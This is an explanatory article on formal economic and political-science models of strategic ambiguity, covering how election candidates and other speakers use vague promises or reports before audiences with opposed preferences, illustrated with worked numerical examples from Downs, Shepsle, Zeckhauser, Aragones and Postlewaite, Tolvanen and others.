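# Formal models of strategic ambiguity before audiences with opposed preferences

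## What counts as an ambiguous message in these models?

Strategic ambiguity is the deliberate use of statements that leave open what the speaker knows or will do. Election candidates are the usual example because most need votes from people who want different things. A manager who addresses workers and shareholders in one speech faces the same problem. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such speakers to find out when vagueness serves them better than silence or the plain truth.

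Much of this work starts from *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), by the American economist Anthony Downs. Downs assumed that citizens vote for the party they expect to benefit them most, and that parties want above all to win office. He argued that ambiguity "increases the number of voters to whom a party may appeal." In a two-party system both parties see this advantage, so neither pushes the other to take a clearer stand.

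Aragones and Postlewaite (1999) open *Ambiguity in Election Games* with this passage, then point out that its claim fits badly with rational voters who have ordinary preferences. Suppose a candidate promises "fair taxes". A voter who wants lower taxes knows that her neighbor, who wants higher ones, heard the same promise. If she understands why the candidate chose those words, she will consider how likely each policy is and count the bad possibilities against him as well as the good ones in his favor, so she has no obvious reason to reward him for being ambiguous.

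The simplest setting has one speaker and two groups. On a scale of positions, the left group's ideal is -1, the right group's is +1, and 0 is a compromise. The speaker sends one message that both groups hear, and each group reacts, for example with votes or ratings.

### Expected utility, the median voter and equilibrium

Utility is a number for how much someone likes an outcome. In *Strategic Ambiguity with Probabilistic Voting*, Asako (2019) gives a voter's favorite policy a utility of 1, the worst a utility of 0, and the one in between a utility of v. The left group therefore gets 1 from policy -1, v from the compromise, and 0 from policy +1. For the right group, the utilities of -1 and +1 are swapped.

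The models evaluate an uncertain outcome by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possibility's utility multiplied by its probability. A candidate who is equally likely to adopt -1 or +1 offers each group ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, while a candidate who firmly promises 0 offers each group v. If v is 0.7, both groups prefer the firm promise, and economists call them risk-averse because they prefer a certain middle position to a gamble with the same average position. If v is 0.3, both groups prefer the gamble and are risk-loving. If v is exactly 0.5, they are indifferent. Most models assume risk aversion, although Asako doubts that the evidence for it covers every political issue.

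The comparison requires options that can be averaged. If the question is which of three cities should become the capital, no city is the average of the other two. Aragones and Postlewaite point out that in such cases even risk-averse voters may prefer a gamble to a certain outcome.

The median voter has as many voters on one side as on the other. If 40 voters are at -1, 20 at 0 and 40 at +1, the median voter is at 0. Hindmoor's *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* describes the contest between candidates as a game of leapfrog. If one candidate stands at -0.4, a rival can stand at -0.3 and win the center and the right, for 60 votes. The first candidate then moves to -0.2, and so on until both reach 0, where anyone who moves away loses 60 to 40. Position 0 is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. The median voter theorem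 generalizes this result. Hindmoor lists seven assumptions behind it, including two vote-seeking parties, a single dimension and perfect information. In the theorem's standard form, each party takes a single point on the line. Without the 20 centrists in the example, any two positions between -1 and +1 would tie.

Two candidates who both stand at 0 are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. When the speaker knows something the audience does not, equilibrium also requires the audience to interpret messages correctly, given the speaker's reasons for sending them. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) illustrates this with a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks both equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job gives Sally a payoff of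 2 and the firm 1. If her ability is low, the undemanding job gives Sally 1 and the firm 3. A wrong placement gives both nothing.

Suppose Sally tells the truth and the firm believes her. If her ability were low and she claimed it was high, she would end up in the demanding job with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. She has no reason to lie, so the firm has no reason to doubt her, and this is an equilibrium. Her message is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked, but the firm still learns everything it needs from it.

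### Five formal meanings of ambiguity

Modelers have given the word "ambiguity" several formal meanings, and results proved for one of them need not hold for the others.

**A lottery over policies.** In the standard representation, set out by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle in *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), a clear candidate picks a point on the policy scale and an ambiguous one picks a probability distribution over points. Asako gives the example of the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, who said he would raise the consumption tax in 2019 unless a severe financial crisis or a similar event occurred. Voters could then assign a probability of, say, 0.95 to the rise and 0.05 to no change. Candidates don't state such probabilities, but according to Asako they shape voters' expectations through their choice of words and the emphasis they give each policy. Aragones and Postlewaite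 define the lottery as the voters' belief about what the candidate really wants. In their model a candidate can shift this belief only so far, because the probability of the candidate's true favorite never falls below a fixed minimum.

In some models, an ambiguous message is a set of policies from which the candidate remains free to choose. "I will govern from the left, and I will settle the measures once I am in office" tells voters the range of possible policies but not how likely each one is. Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, describe a platform by its center, which is the candidate's ideology, and its width, which is the candidate's ambiguity. A narrow platform on the two-group scale might run from -0.6 to -0.4 and a wide one from -1 to 0. After the election the winner picks whatever policy in the set has turned out to be expedient, so width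 is valuable to the candidate apart from its effect on votes. Most studies that use sets take the probabilities within the set as given, as Asako observes, whereas in lottery models the candidate chooses them freely. Asako thinks real candidates have some control over the probabilities but not full control. The groups with opposed preferences need not all be voters. In *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections*, candidates may announce a range because they have to please both the median voter and their campaign contributors.

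One kind of ambiguous message is a coarse statement about a fact. A finance minister who knows that the deficit will be 4.6 percent says, "The deficit will come in between 3 and 5 percent." This is true but less precise than what the minister knows. If listeners consider every figure in the range equally likely, they will plan for 4 percent. "Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one informed speaker and one listener, and shows that in every equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which range the fact lies in.

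In the 1968 presidential campaign, Richard Nixon said of the Vietnam War, "I have a plan." A candidate set on escalation could have said this, and so could a candidate set on withdrawal. If both would say it, they are **pooling**, and the statement doesn't change voters' beliefs. Silence has the same effect when every kind of candidate keeps silent.

Sally's case also has a pooling equilibrium, which Farrell and Rabin call babbling. If the firm ignores what she says, it expects a payoff of 1.5 from the undemanding job and 0.5 from the demanding one, so it always gives her the undemanding job. Since her words change nothing, she may as well say things unrelated to her ability, which justifies the firm in ignoring her. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd as a prediction for two parties who share a language and an interest in the right placement.

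**Audiences can read the same wording differently.** Nixon's opponent Hubert Humphrey campaigned on "law and order with justice". The right group may hear "law and order" and the left group "justice". Suppose each group puts a probability of 0.8 on getting its own ideal policy and 0.2 on getting the other group's. Both then expect a utility of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from an even gamble. But the two groups' beliefs cannot both be correct. If the groups hold the same beliefs about a candidate who will adopt either -1 or +1, their expected utilities add up to 1, so whatever the candidate gains with one group he loses with the other.

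The kind of ambiguity in Humphrey's slogan is probably closest to what people have in mind when they complain about politicians who are all things to all men. It also fits least well with equilibrium, because at least one audience misjudges the speaker. Some modelers allow for such misjudgments. Asako mentions work by Jensen (2009) in which voters wrongly believe that the candidate they favor stands closer to them than he does.

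### Unclear statements, unsure listeners and lies

Voters can be unsure of a party's position even when its statement is clear, for example when the party publishes an exact tax schedule that most voters never read or that newspapers report wrongly. A listener can also be quite confident about what a vague slogan means. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, therefore uses "unclarity" for the party's side and "uncertainty" for the voter's side.

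Tiemann combines this with an older distinction from economics between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. In his survey experiments, a party under risk appears as a range of three neighboring points on a scale. Under uncertainty, respondents read a text and have to work out where the party might stand. Election researchers nearly always use "ambiguity" for choices with known odds, while behavioral economists and psychologists use it for unknown odds. A finding that people dislike "ambiguity" may have little bearing on Shepsle's candidates, since Shepsle said explicitly that he always meant risk.

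A vague message also differs from a lie in that the set of policies it announces includes the one the candidate plans to enact. A candidate who announces the range from -1 to 0 and then enacts -0.8 has kept her word, but if she announces that range while planning to enact +0.5, she has lied. Aragonès and Neeman leave lies out of their model, following Shepsle's assumption that politicians tell half-truths but do not spread false information. Downs did consider lying in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. He argued that a party that keeps making false promises can gain votes if it gets voters to believe them, and so has good reason to encourage voters to be irrational.

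In cheap-talk models, literal truth matters much less. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and a firm that understood this language would place her just as well. In equilibrium, a message means whatever the audience correctly infers from it. Suppose Sally preferred the demanding job whatever her ability, and so always claimed that her ability was high. The firm would know this, so it would not be deceived, but it would also learn nothing from the claim. This outcome is called pooling.

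### Promises and reports of fact

These models differ most deeply in what the message is about. In election models, it is about what the speaker will do. The positions -1 and +1 are the policies the two groups want, and in many of these models, including Asako's, the winner must choose a policy according to the announced probabilities. In cheap-talk models, the message is about the state, which the speaker knows but cannot change. Here -1 and +1 are the amounts by which the two groups' preferred responses differ from the speaker's. If the state is 5 and the speaker wants both groups to respond with 5, the left group prefers 4 and the right group prefers 6.

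A candidate who commits to a coin toss between -1 and +1 hides nothing, because the policy has not been chosen yet. Even a voter who knew everything about her would face even odds. Downs's puzzle is clearest in this case, since the candidate can gain only if voters like those odds. A speaker who gives a vague report, by contrast, withholds a fact that already exists. Listeners who interpret messages correctly will consider why the speaker withheld it and adjust their beliefs accordingly.

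In Aragones and Postlewaite's model, campaign promises are not binding, and the winner enacts the policy he likes best. A campaign statement can therefore matter only as information about the candidate's preferences, which he knows and voters do not. Aragones and Postlewaite cite Harrington's (1992) result that if candidates can say anything without penalty, they all send the same signal and voters learn nothing, because a candidate who would be hurt by an honest statement can copy his rival's. To give campaigns some effect, they suppose that candidates can back their statements with evidence, such as a voting record or past tax returns, that a rival with a different history cannot produce.

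Other models penalize candidates for breaking promises. In a model by Banks (1990), which Aragones and Postlewaite summarize, candidates with strong policy preferences reveal them when the penalty is high enough. When it is low, campaign statements carry no information, and as it approaches zero the model turns into Harrington's. Without a penalty, a promise is cheap talk about the candidate's own intentions.

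## When can a vague candidate beat a clear one?

Suppose a candidate's promise binds her, and she may promise a gamble. *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (Zeckhauser, 1969) presents an early model of majority voting over gambles. In its example, the 101 members of a club must agree on one form of entertainment. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football fans find the musical almost as bad as the ballet, and the ballet fans find it little better than football.

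In pairwise votes, the musical beats football by 51 to 50, because the ballet fans dislike football slightly more than the musical. It beats ballet by the same margin, so it is the Condorcet winner. Yet a coin toss between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 to 1. Majority voting counts which option each member prefers but not by how much, so the result doesn't reflect how little nearly everyone cares for the musical. Zeckhauser suspected that American politics might work the same way, with the center winning even when left and right would both prefer a gamble on the extremes.

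He also worked out when the compromise survives. Suppose there is one voter on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, and each rates his favorite option 100 and his least favorite 0. The compromise is safe if the left and right voters' ratings of it add up to more than 100. If the left voter rates it 70, he prefers a gamble between the left and right options only when the left option has more than a 70 percent chance. If the right voter rates it 60, he prefers the gamble only when the right option has more than a 60 percent chance, and no gamble can satisfy both. But if the left voter rates the compromise 40 and the right voter rates it 20, any gamble that gives the left option between a 40 and 80 percent chance beats it.

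### The shape of the loss

Suppose two groups of voters have ideal policies of -1 and +1. A clear candidate promises 0, while her vague rival offers an equal chance of -1 or +1. Each voter's loss grows with the distance between the policy and her ideal, and she votes for the candidate with the lower expected loss.

Suppose a voter's loss is the square of her distance from the policy. The clear candidate's policy of 0 is one unit from every voter, so each has a loss of 1. The vague candidate's coin flip between -1 and +1 gives a voter at -1 no loss if it lands on her side and a loss of 2² = 4 if it doesn't, for an average of 2. Voters at +1 face the same losses, so both groups vote for the clear candidate. If the loss is instead the square root of the distance, the clear candidate still gives each voter a loss of 1. The bad side of the coin now gives a loss of √2, or about 1.41, so the average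 loss from the flip is about 0.71 and both groups vote for the vague candidate.

| Loss | Cost of a sure 0 | Cost of the coin flip | Utility of the compromise (best policy 1, worst 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance squared | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Distance | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Square root of distance | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The groups disagree equally in every row of the table, so opposed preferences alone do not make vagueness win. The outcome depends on whether the second step away from a voter's ideal adds more loss than the first, or less. It adds less when the loss is the square root of the distance, where a voter at -1 or +1 has a loss of 1 from a compromise at 0 and about 1.41 from the opposite extreme. In an electorate of 40 voters at -1, 20 at 0 and 40 at +1, a fair coin flip between -1 and +1 then beats the center by 80 to 20, as does any coin that lands on -1 with a probability between 0.29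 and 0.71. When the loss is the square of the distance, no coin wins, because weighting the coin toward -1 enough to attract the left group makes it worse for the right group.

In *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, Shepsle applied this reasoning to candidates on a policy line. As Aragones and Postlewaite describe his model, the incumbent must offer a single point and the challenger a lottery. The challenger can win only if a majority of voters are risk-loving and have ideal points near the median voter's. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, call this the benchmark for later work, but note that it is hard to reconcile with evidence that voters are on average somewhat risk-averse.

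Callander and Wilson keep the squared loss but change how voters compare candidates. Their voters judge each candidate directly, then add a bonus or penalty for how she compares with her rival. In their example formula, the bonus is the rival's share of the two candidates' combined distance from the voter, minus one half. For the voter at -1 again, if the vague candidate turns out to be at -1, the clear one accounts for the whole distance, and he gets a bonus of 0.5. If he turns out to be at +1, he is two units away and she is one, so he gets a penalty of 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17. On average, the vague candidate gains 0.17 from the comparison and the clear one loses as much. The vague candidate still does one unit worse on average in the direct judgment, so he wins only if voters give the comparison more than three times as much weight. When voters care enough about comparisons, both candidates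 become vague in equilibrium, and voters are worse off than if a rule had forced the candidates to be clear.

### Why a winning lottery can always lose

A lottery that beats the compromise is itself easy to beat. Suppose the one lover of musicals slightly prefers football to ballet. Football then beats the coin toss by 51 to 50, because she and the football fans would all rather have football for certain than a coin toss between football and ballet. But the musical beats football, and the coin toss beats the musical, so majority voting produces a cycle.

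Zeckhauser showed that every lottery over three options loses to some other lottery when none of the options is a majority's first choice and there are no ties. A lottery over two options loses to whichever of them wins a head-to-head vote, because everyone who prefers that option would rather have it for certain. A lottery over three options is a mixture of one option and a lottery over the other two. Replacing the two-option lottery with the option that beats it gives a lottery over only two options, which defeats the original.

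Peter Fishburn proved a far more general version in "Lotteries and Social Choice" (1972). Aragones and Postlewaite report that his result covers any set of options, finite or infinite, and requires only weak assumptions about preferences. If all lotteries over the options compete, the only possible Condorcet winner is a sure option. This is a serious problem for Downs's account of ambiguity. When two candidates care only about winning and choose from the same list, the winner in equilibrium must hold an offer that nothing on the list defeats, and by Fishburn's theorem that offer is never vague.

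To get vagueness in equilibrium, a modeler therefore has to drop one of Fishburn's assumptions. Some give candidates another aim besides votes, such as freedom of action in office. Others, including Shepsle, give the two candidates different lists. Shepsle's incumbent can be read as someone whose record has already made his position clear. Shepsle also discussed such constraints in *A Note on Zeckhauser's "Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives"* (1970). But different lists do not guarantee an equilibrium. In the club example, an incumbent who could switch from the musical to football would beat the coin toss, and the challenger would then want a different lottery. According to Callander and Wilson, Zeckhauser and Shepsle showed only that voters sometimes prefer the vague candidate, not that two competing candidates would settle on vagueness.

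### Saying little instead of promising a gamble

The American political scientist Benjamin Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, doubts that lotteries describe political vagueness. He objects that the lottery theory makes weak predictions and explains only some kinds of ambiguous behavior. It requires voters to accept risk, which they may not do. It also assumes that people maximize expected utility, an assumption that fitted poorly with the experiments of the time. Page cites studies in which subjects misjudged the odds of a gamble. He also cites the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, in which people's choices between gambles contradict expected utility theory.

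Page proposes that candidates choose how much to emphasize each topic. Any definite stand on a divisive issue loses some voters, while nearly everyone likes peace, prosperity and honest government. A candidate therefore talks about these shared goals and says as little as possible about specific policies, so that voters will judge her mainly on the goals.

An example shows why voters' attitude to risk doesn't matter here. Suppose every voter gives a candidate 1 for her commitment to peace, and the voters at -1 and +1 give her 0.75 for standing at 0 on a divisive issue. If she divides her emphasis equally, they rate her at 0.875. If she gives the divisive issue only a tenth of her emphasis, they rate her at 0.975. With the square-root loss, the ratings are about 0.65 and 0.93, so she still does better by saying less about the issue. Page notes that, whatever voters think of risk, putting all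 her emphasis on the shared goal is better for a candidate than putting any on a single stand on the divisive issue. He adds that real candidates do not fully control what voters attend to and must put some minimal emphasis on divisive matters.

Page also considers whether vagueness might help candidates because citizens project their own wishes onto them. He finds no obvious reason why this projection should be favorable on balance, since other citizens may project what they dislike.

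Page's theory leaves out the votes a party can lose by staying silent. Basu and Knowles (2025), in *The revelation incentive for issue engagement in campaigns*, model voters who dislike not knowing where a party stands. Voters who care about an issue are less inclined to support a party whose view on it they have never heard, even when only a minority shares that view. Giving an unpopular position some emphasis then gains the party votes. Page's conclusion holds only if voters do not hold a missing position against the party.

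### Three cities and two candidates

Aragones and Postlewaite again model ambiguity as a lottery over policies, but they no longer assume that policies lie on a line. Suppose three cities, West, Middle and East, lie in a row with 100 voters each, and an election decides which becomes the capital. Each voter values her own city at 1, her second choice at x and the remaining city at 0. Voters in West and East rank Middle second, so Middle beats either of the other cities by 200 votes to 100.

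Ana convinces the voters that she wants Middle. Ben rules out Middle and convinces them that he is equally likely to choose West or East. A voter in West or East gets x from Ana and, on average, one half from Ben. Ben therefore wins by 200 to 100 whenever x is below one half, although Ana has promised the Condorcet winner. Aragones and Postlewaite call preferences with x below one half intense. Ben can still win when there are more cities, but preferences must be more intense. If there are eleven cities and Ben gives ten of them equal chances, a voter in one of those ten is sure to prefer him only if her second choice is worth less than 0.1 to her.

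Ana could answer with a lottery of her own, and the outcome depends on the minimum probability that voters attach to each candidate's true favorite. Suppose x is 0.2 and Ben's true favorite is West, with a minimum of 0.6. He can offer West with probability 0.6 and East with probability 0.4. This lottery is worth 0.6 to West's voters and 0.4 to East's, while a sure Middle is worth only 0.2 to either. If Ana's minimum on Middle is 0.9, she cannot match Ben's offer in either outer city, because the most she can offer either one is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28.

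If Ana's minimum is also 0.6, she can offer Middle with probability 0.6 and East with probability 0.4. East's voters then value her at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52, while Ben can offer them at most 0.4. Middle's voters value her at 0.6 or more and Ben at 0.52 or less. So Ana wins by 200 to 100, but only because she is vague. She can win with a clear promise of Middle if Ben's minimum on West is above 0.8, because East's voters then prefer a certain Middle to the small chance of East that he can offer.

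Aragones and Postlewaite's first proposition generalizes the example. Suppose a Condorcet winner exists but is not the first choice of a majority, and every voter has intense preferences. Then, for some minimum probabilities for the two candidates, an equilibrium exists and the winning offer is ambiguous. Either candidate may win. With other minimums, each offer loses to some offer the opponent could make, so no equilibrium exists in which each candidate settles on one offer.

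*A note on strategic ambiguity and coalition structure in electoral competition* (Sivapragassam, 2026) shows that their condition for a winning offer by a candidate like Ana is not sufficient, because they checked the opponent's best reply only at two extreme points. The error does not affect Ana's win in the example, since her offer beats everything open to Ben.

In the second proposition, the candidates do not know how intense the voters' preferences are. Each group's x is drawn independently from a distribution that favors low values, and each candidate's minimum probability on their own favorite is above one half. Ben has no chance if he plainly names West, because Ana can then name Middle. Any vagueness gives him some chance, so he must be vague. Ana's best reply to a vague opponent is also to be vague. In equilibrium, both put the smallest possible probability on their own favorite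 and the rest on East, which neither of them wants.

An even lottery over West and East beats a sure Middle if both outer groups have an x below one half. If the chance of that is 0.8 for each group, the lottery wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Even odds are Ben's best choice against a sure Middle, since shifting them toward one group loses more with the other than it gains with the first. His minimum prevents even odds, so he gets as close to them as he can.

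In the third proposition, each party maximizes its share of the vote and may offer any lottery. Vagueness then disappears once the number of parties exceeds the number of voters divided by the size of the smallest group with a common favorite. Suppose that group makes up 10 percent of the electorate and eleven parties compete, so at least one party must receive less than 10 percent. If some party were vague in equilibrium, at least one group would have no party plainly promising its favorite. The weakest party could then gain votes by promising that favorite and winning the whole group, so no equilibrium can include a vague party. By the same rule, four parties suffice for three equal cities. But if dozens of cities could become the capital and only a few parties compete, some party may gain by ruling out its rivals' choices and committing to none of the others.

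When Ben's lottery wins, a majority would vote against banning such offers, but whether voters should want a ban is less clear. Aragones and Postlewaite suggest judging a ban from the position of someone who does not know which group she will belong to. In the three equal cities with x at 0.2, she would expect a utility of about 0.47 from a sure Middle and 0.37 from an even lottery over West and East, so she would want the ban. If Middle had only 50 voters, she would expect 0.36 from Middle and 0.42 from the lottery, so she would oppose the ban, even though Middle would still be the Condorcet winner.

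### A promise that both ends take for their own

In the models so far, all voters assign the same probabilities to the policies that a vague promise might lead to. Tolvanen (2024), in *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms*, lets fully rational voters assign different probabilities, and finds that a vague candidate can then win when voters are risk-averse and policies lie on an ordinary left-right line.

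In Tolvanen's model, voters and candidates come from the same population. A common event has shifted everyone's preferences either left or right, with equal probability, and nobody observes which. Suppose that after a shift to the left, each citizen is a leftist with probability 0.4, a rightist with probability 0.2 and a centrist otherwise. After a shift to the right, the first two probabilities are swapped. Citizens know only their own type. Two citizens are picked at random as candidates, and each commits to one policy or to a set of policies. The winner enacts her favorite of the policies she committed to. Leftists and rightists get a payoff of 1 from their own policy, 0 from the opposite one and u from the center.

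One candidate promises 0. The other promises only that she will not govern from the center, which leaves -1 and +1 open. If centrists never make that promise, she must be a leftist or a rightist. A leftist voter treats her own leanings as evidence about the country, and puts the probability that it has moved left at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. If it has, two thirds of non-centrist candidates are leftists, and if it has not, one third are. The voter therefore thinks the vague candidate is a leftist with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. A rightist voter, by the same reasoning, thinks the candidate is a rightist with probability 5/9.

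The two probabilities add up to more than 1, as they did with Humphrey's slogan, but here each group draws the correct inference from what it knows. Leftist voters who met such candidates over many elections would find that 5 in 9 of the candidates were leftists.

If u is below 5/9, both extremes vote for the vague candidate, and in a large electorate she beats the centrist by about 60 to 40. An open leftist would lose to the same centrist, because the rightists would join the center against her. In general, if p is the probability of the more common extreme type and q that of the rarer one, both extremes support the vague candidate as long as u is no higher than (p² + q²) / (p + q)². This threshold always exceeds one half when p is larger than q, so even moderately risk-averse voters can support her. It can also exceed 0.75, the utility that voters with a squared loss get from the compromise.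 For example, it is 0.755 when p is 0.48 and q is 0.08, so these voters would support the vague candidate even though they would reject a coin flip. As p and q become equal, a voter's own leanings tell her nothing about the candidate, the threshold falls to one half, and the vague promise becomes a coin flip again.

The model works only if candidates can credibly rule out the center and care about policy, so that a leftist in office will act as one. If they care mostly about holding office, centrists may also make the vague promise, and the voters' inference weakens. Voters must also be unsure how the rest of the country leans. If they saw an accurate poll on policy, voters at both ends would learn which way the country had moved, and they would no longer both be optimistic. A poll of voting intentions alone would not have this effect, because it would show only that about 60 percent support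 the vague candidate, which everyone expected.

For almost the same values of u, there is also an equilibrium in which all candidates announce their true positions because they expect voters to draw unfavorable conclusions from a vague promise. Tolvanen argues that such conclusions are hard to justify when leftists and rightists have equal reason to be vague. Tolvanen also proves that vagueness by both extremes is the only equilibrium to survive a stricter test of beliefs, provided that centrists favor one of the extremes and vague promises carry some small cost. The case for vagueness is strongest against a known centrist, because an extremist who speaks plainly is certain to lose and so risks nothing by being vague. Tolvanen reports that candidates in a laboratory version of the model were vague more often in that situation.

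Before they know who is running, voters may want to ban vague promises. With p at 0.4, q at 0.2 and centrists who have no preference between the extremes, every type of voter would favor a ban if u is between 0.50 and 0.56, even though vague candidates would win without one. If u is below 0.50, voters at the extremes dislike the center enough to want to keep the gamble that vague candidates offer.

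After the election, at least a third of the vague winner's supporters discover that she belongs to the other side. Tolvanen compares this with the Austrian Freedom Party (FPÖ), which won almost 27 percent of the vote in 1999, lost much of its working-class support through market-friendly reforms in government, and fell to 10 percent in 2002. The case fits the model, but the party's losses may have had other causes. In a version of the model with repeated elections, the winner's record in office reveals her type. She can still beat a vague extremist, because the voters who share her preferences now know it, but she loses to the next centrist who runs against her.

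## Why would a candidate stay vague if voters dislike it?

In the models discussed so far, a candidate is vague because vagueness wins votes. A candidate may also accept a loss of votes in return for something else, such as more freedom in office. In other models, vagueness would lose votes if voters assessed candidates accurately, but it wins votes because they misjudge vague promises or compare candidates in a way that favors vagueness.

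### A free hand in office

In Aragonès and Neeman's model, candidates have no favorite policy during the campaign. They want to win, and they value the freedom that an ambiguous platform gives the winner, for instance because they hope to sell policies to lobbyists. The winner receives k + a, where k is the value of office itself and a is the ambiguity of the winning platform. The loser receives nothing, so a candidate's expected payoff is the probability of winning times k + a.

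In the game, each candidate first chooses a left, center or right ideology. Once both ideologies are public, each candidate chooses a low or high level of ambiguity. Voters support the candidate whose ideology is closer to their own, and with few exceptions they consider ambiguity only when the two ideologies are the same. The candidates don't know exactly how many voters are on the left, in the center and on the right.

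Suppose k is 1, low ambiguity is 0 and high ambiguity is 0.5. If both candidates choose the center and are vague, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. But either could become clear, win for certain and receive 1. Both therefore end up clear, and each expects only 0.5.

Now suppose one of the candidates moves to the left. He wins if leftists are a majority, which has a probability of 0.4. Leftists vote for him however vague he is, and everyone else votes for the centrist however vague she is. Since neither can gain votes by being clear, both choose high ambiguity. His expected payoff is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 he had in the center, and hers is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If he moved back, they would again have to compete by being clear.

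Aragonès and Neeman compare vague candidates to the competing shops in a model by d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979). Shops next door to each other would start a price war, so they locate far apart and both charge more. Voters dislike vagueness as customers dislike high prices, and candidates take positions far apart so that both can stay vague without losing too many votes.

A candidate gains by moving left only if the chance of a leftist majority is more than half of (k + low ambiguity)/(k + high ambiguity). In the example, the threshold is one third. If k is 4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.44, and the candidate's expected payoff is 1.8 if he moves left and 2 if he stays in the center. He therefore stays, and both candidates are clear, as in the median voter theorem. They are also clear if they know the median voter's position, since neither would then gain by leaving it.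 The candidates must also commit to an ideology before they choose how vague to be, for instance by entering a party's primary. If they chose both at once, each would gain by moving to the other's position.

In another version, candidates can choose any position and any width, the payoff is k + a², and voters have squared losses. The median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When k is above about 2.06, both candidates promise exactly 0.5. When k is below 1.33, they move apart and become vague, and in between either outcome is possible. If k is 1, the candidates announce ranges centered on -0.25 and 1.25, each extending 1.87 in both directions. The ranges overlap from -0.62 to 1.62, so candidates with different ideologies may well enact the same policy.

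Each candidate then expects a payoff of 2.25, and a voter at 0.5 expects a loss of 1.73. If both candidates were clear in the center, those figures would be 0.5 and 0. These voters are as risk-averse as any in the earlier models and would reward a clear candidate, but the reward is too small to make either candidate take a clear position.

### Hiding one's aims until the next election

An incumbent may have firm policy goals and still prefer that voters not know them. *The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1987) models a governing party that cares about both policy and staying in office. Everyone knows that the rival party's ideal policy is 0. The governing party's ideal lies to the right of 0 and shifts over time, and only that party knows where it is.

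In Alesina and Cukierman's model, voters observe the results of policy, such as the inflation rate, but not the policy itself. Results also depend on chance, and the government can choose how precisely its procedures control them. Ambiguity is the variance of the random part of the results. After the election the winner follows its own ideal policy, so voters use first-term results to estimate what the government would do in a second term.

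Without noise, voters could work out the government's preferences exactly, so it would gain nothing from moderation and would follow its preferred policy. With noise, a more moderate policy makes the government look more moderate, so it moves toward the rival's position. Voters who know how much it wants to be re-elected allow for this, and their estimate of its preferences is right on average.

A government can gain by hiding its ideal policy even if voters are right on average. Suppose its ideal is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and its chance of re-election is 0.7 minus a tenth of the position that voters expect. If voters know the ideal, the chance is 0.6 for a government at 1 and 0.4 for a government at 3. If they know nothing, they expect 2, and the chance is 0.5 either way. Hiding the ideal leaves the average chance unchanged but raises it for the government at 3, which loses more from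 defeat. If the loss from defeat is the squared distance from the rival's policy, and that policy is 0, the loss is 1 for a government at 1 and 9 for a government at 3. The expected loss is therefore 2.9 when voters know the ideal and 2.5 when they don't. A government that must choose its procedures before it knows its own future preferences will therefore want to hide those preferences.

Noise also has drawbacks, because the government controls policy less precisely and moves away from its ideal in the first term. Alesina and Cukierman prove that the benefit exceeds these drawbacks for some parameter values, even if voters are slightly risk-averse. Risk aversion lowers the vague government's chance of re-election, but a small loss of votes doesn't cancel the gain from concealment. A government that cared nothing about the future would choose no ambiguity, and one that cared only about office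 would choose none when voters are risk-averse. Voters lose information they need to choose between the parties, although first-term policy is more moderate than it would be under a fully transparent government.

### Donors, party members and voters

In *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections*, Alberto Alesina and Richard Holden place policies on a line from 0 to 1. The median voter is probably near 0.5, and campaign donors sit at the two ends. The candidates care about which policy wins. Suppose the left candidate's ideal is 0.2, the right candidate's is 0.75, and each must announce a single point. Without donors, they announce about 0.36 and 0.62. Donations move these positions further apart, because money helps win voters in the middle and donors give more to a candidate who is closer to them. If the two donors are equally strong, their gifts cancel out, and the only effect is more extreme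 policy.

Now suppose voters and donors don't know whether the left candidate is a moderate or an extremist. She can announce a range of policies, and if she wins she enacts her favorite within it. When both types announce the same range, voters and donors treat the candidate as something in between. Say a known extremist would win 40 percent of the time because she puts off the center, and a known moderate would also win 40 percent because she raises little money. If a candidate who could be either wins 50 percent of the time, neither type wants to reveal herself. Risk-averse voters may like her less because of the uncertainty, but both types still do better by announcing the range as long as it gives them more than a 40 percent chance of winning.

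The argument works only if a candidate is most likely to win when she seems to fall between the moderate and the extremist. If the chance of winning instead rises steadily toward the center, the moderate does better by revealing her position, and the extremist then wants to imitate her. Alesina and Holden prove that their model has neither a vague nor a revealing equilibrium when the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere within a fixed interval. They find a vague equilibrium under another distribution, in which each additional dollar has a larger effect than the one before. They think the result may require such increasing returns, which would make it a rather special case.

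Primaries give candidates a reason to be vague that doesn't depend on donors. Two candidates for the left party's nomination don't yet know whom the right party will nominate. If one reveals her position now, voters will remember it in the general election. If she announces only a range, she can decide whether to be more specific once she knows her opponent. When the two candidates' ideal policies are such that being clear would help neither in the primary, this option is enough to keep both vague. It loses its value if the other party's nominee is already known. Alesina and Holden note that a long Senate voting record makes it harder for a presidential candidate to keep such options open.

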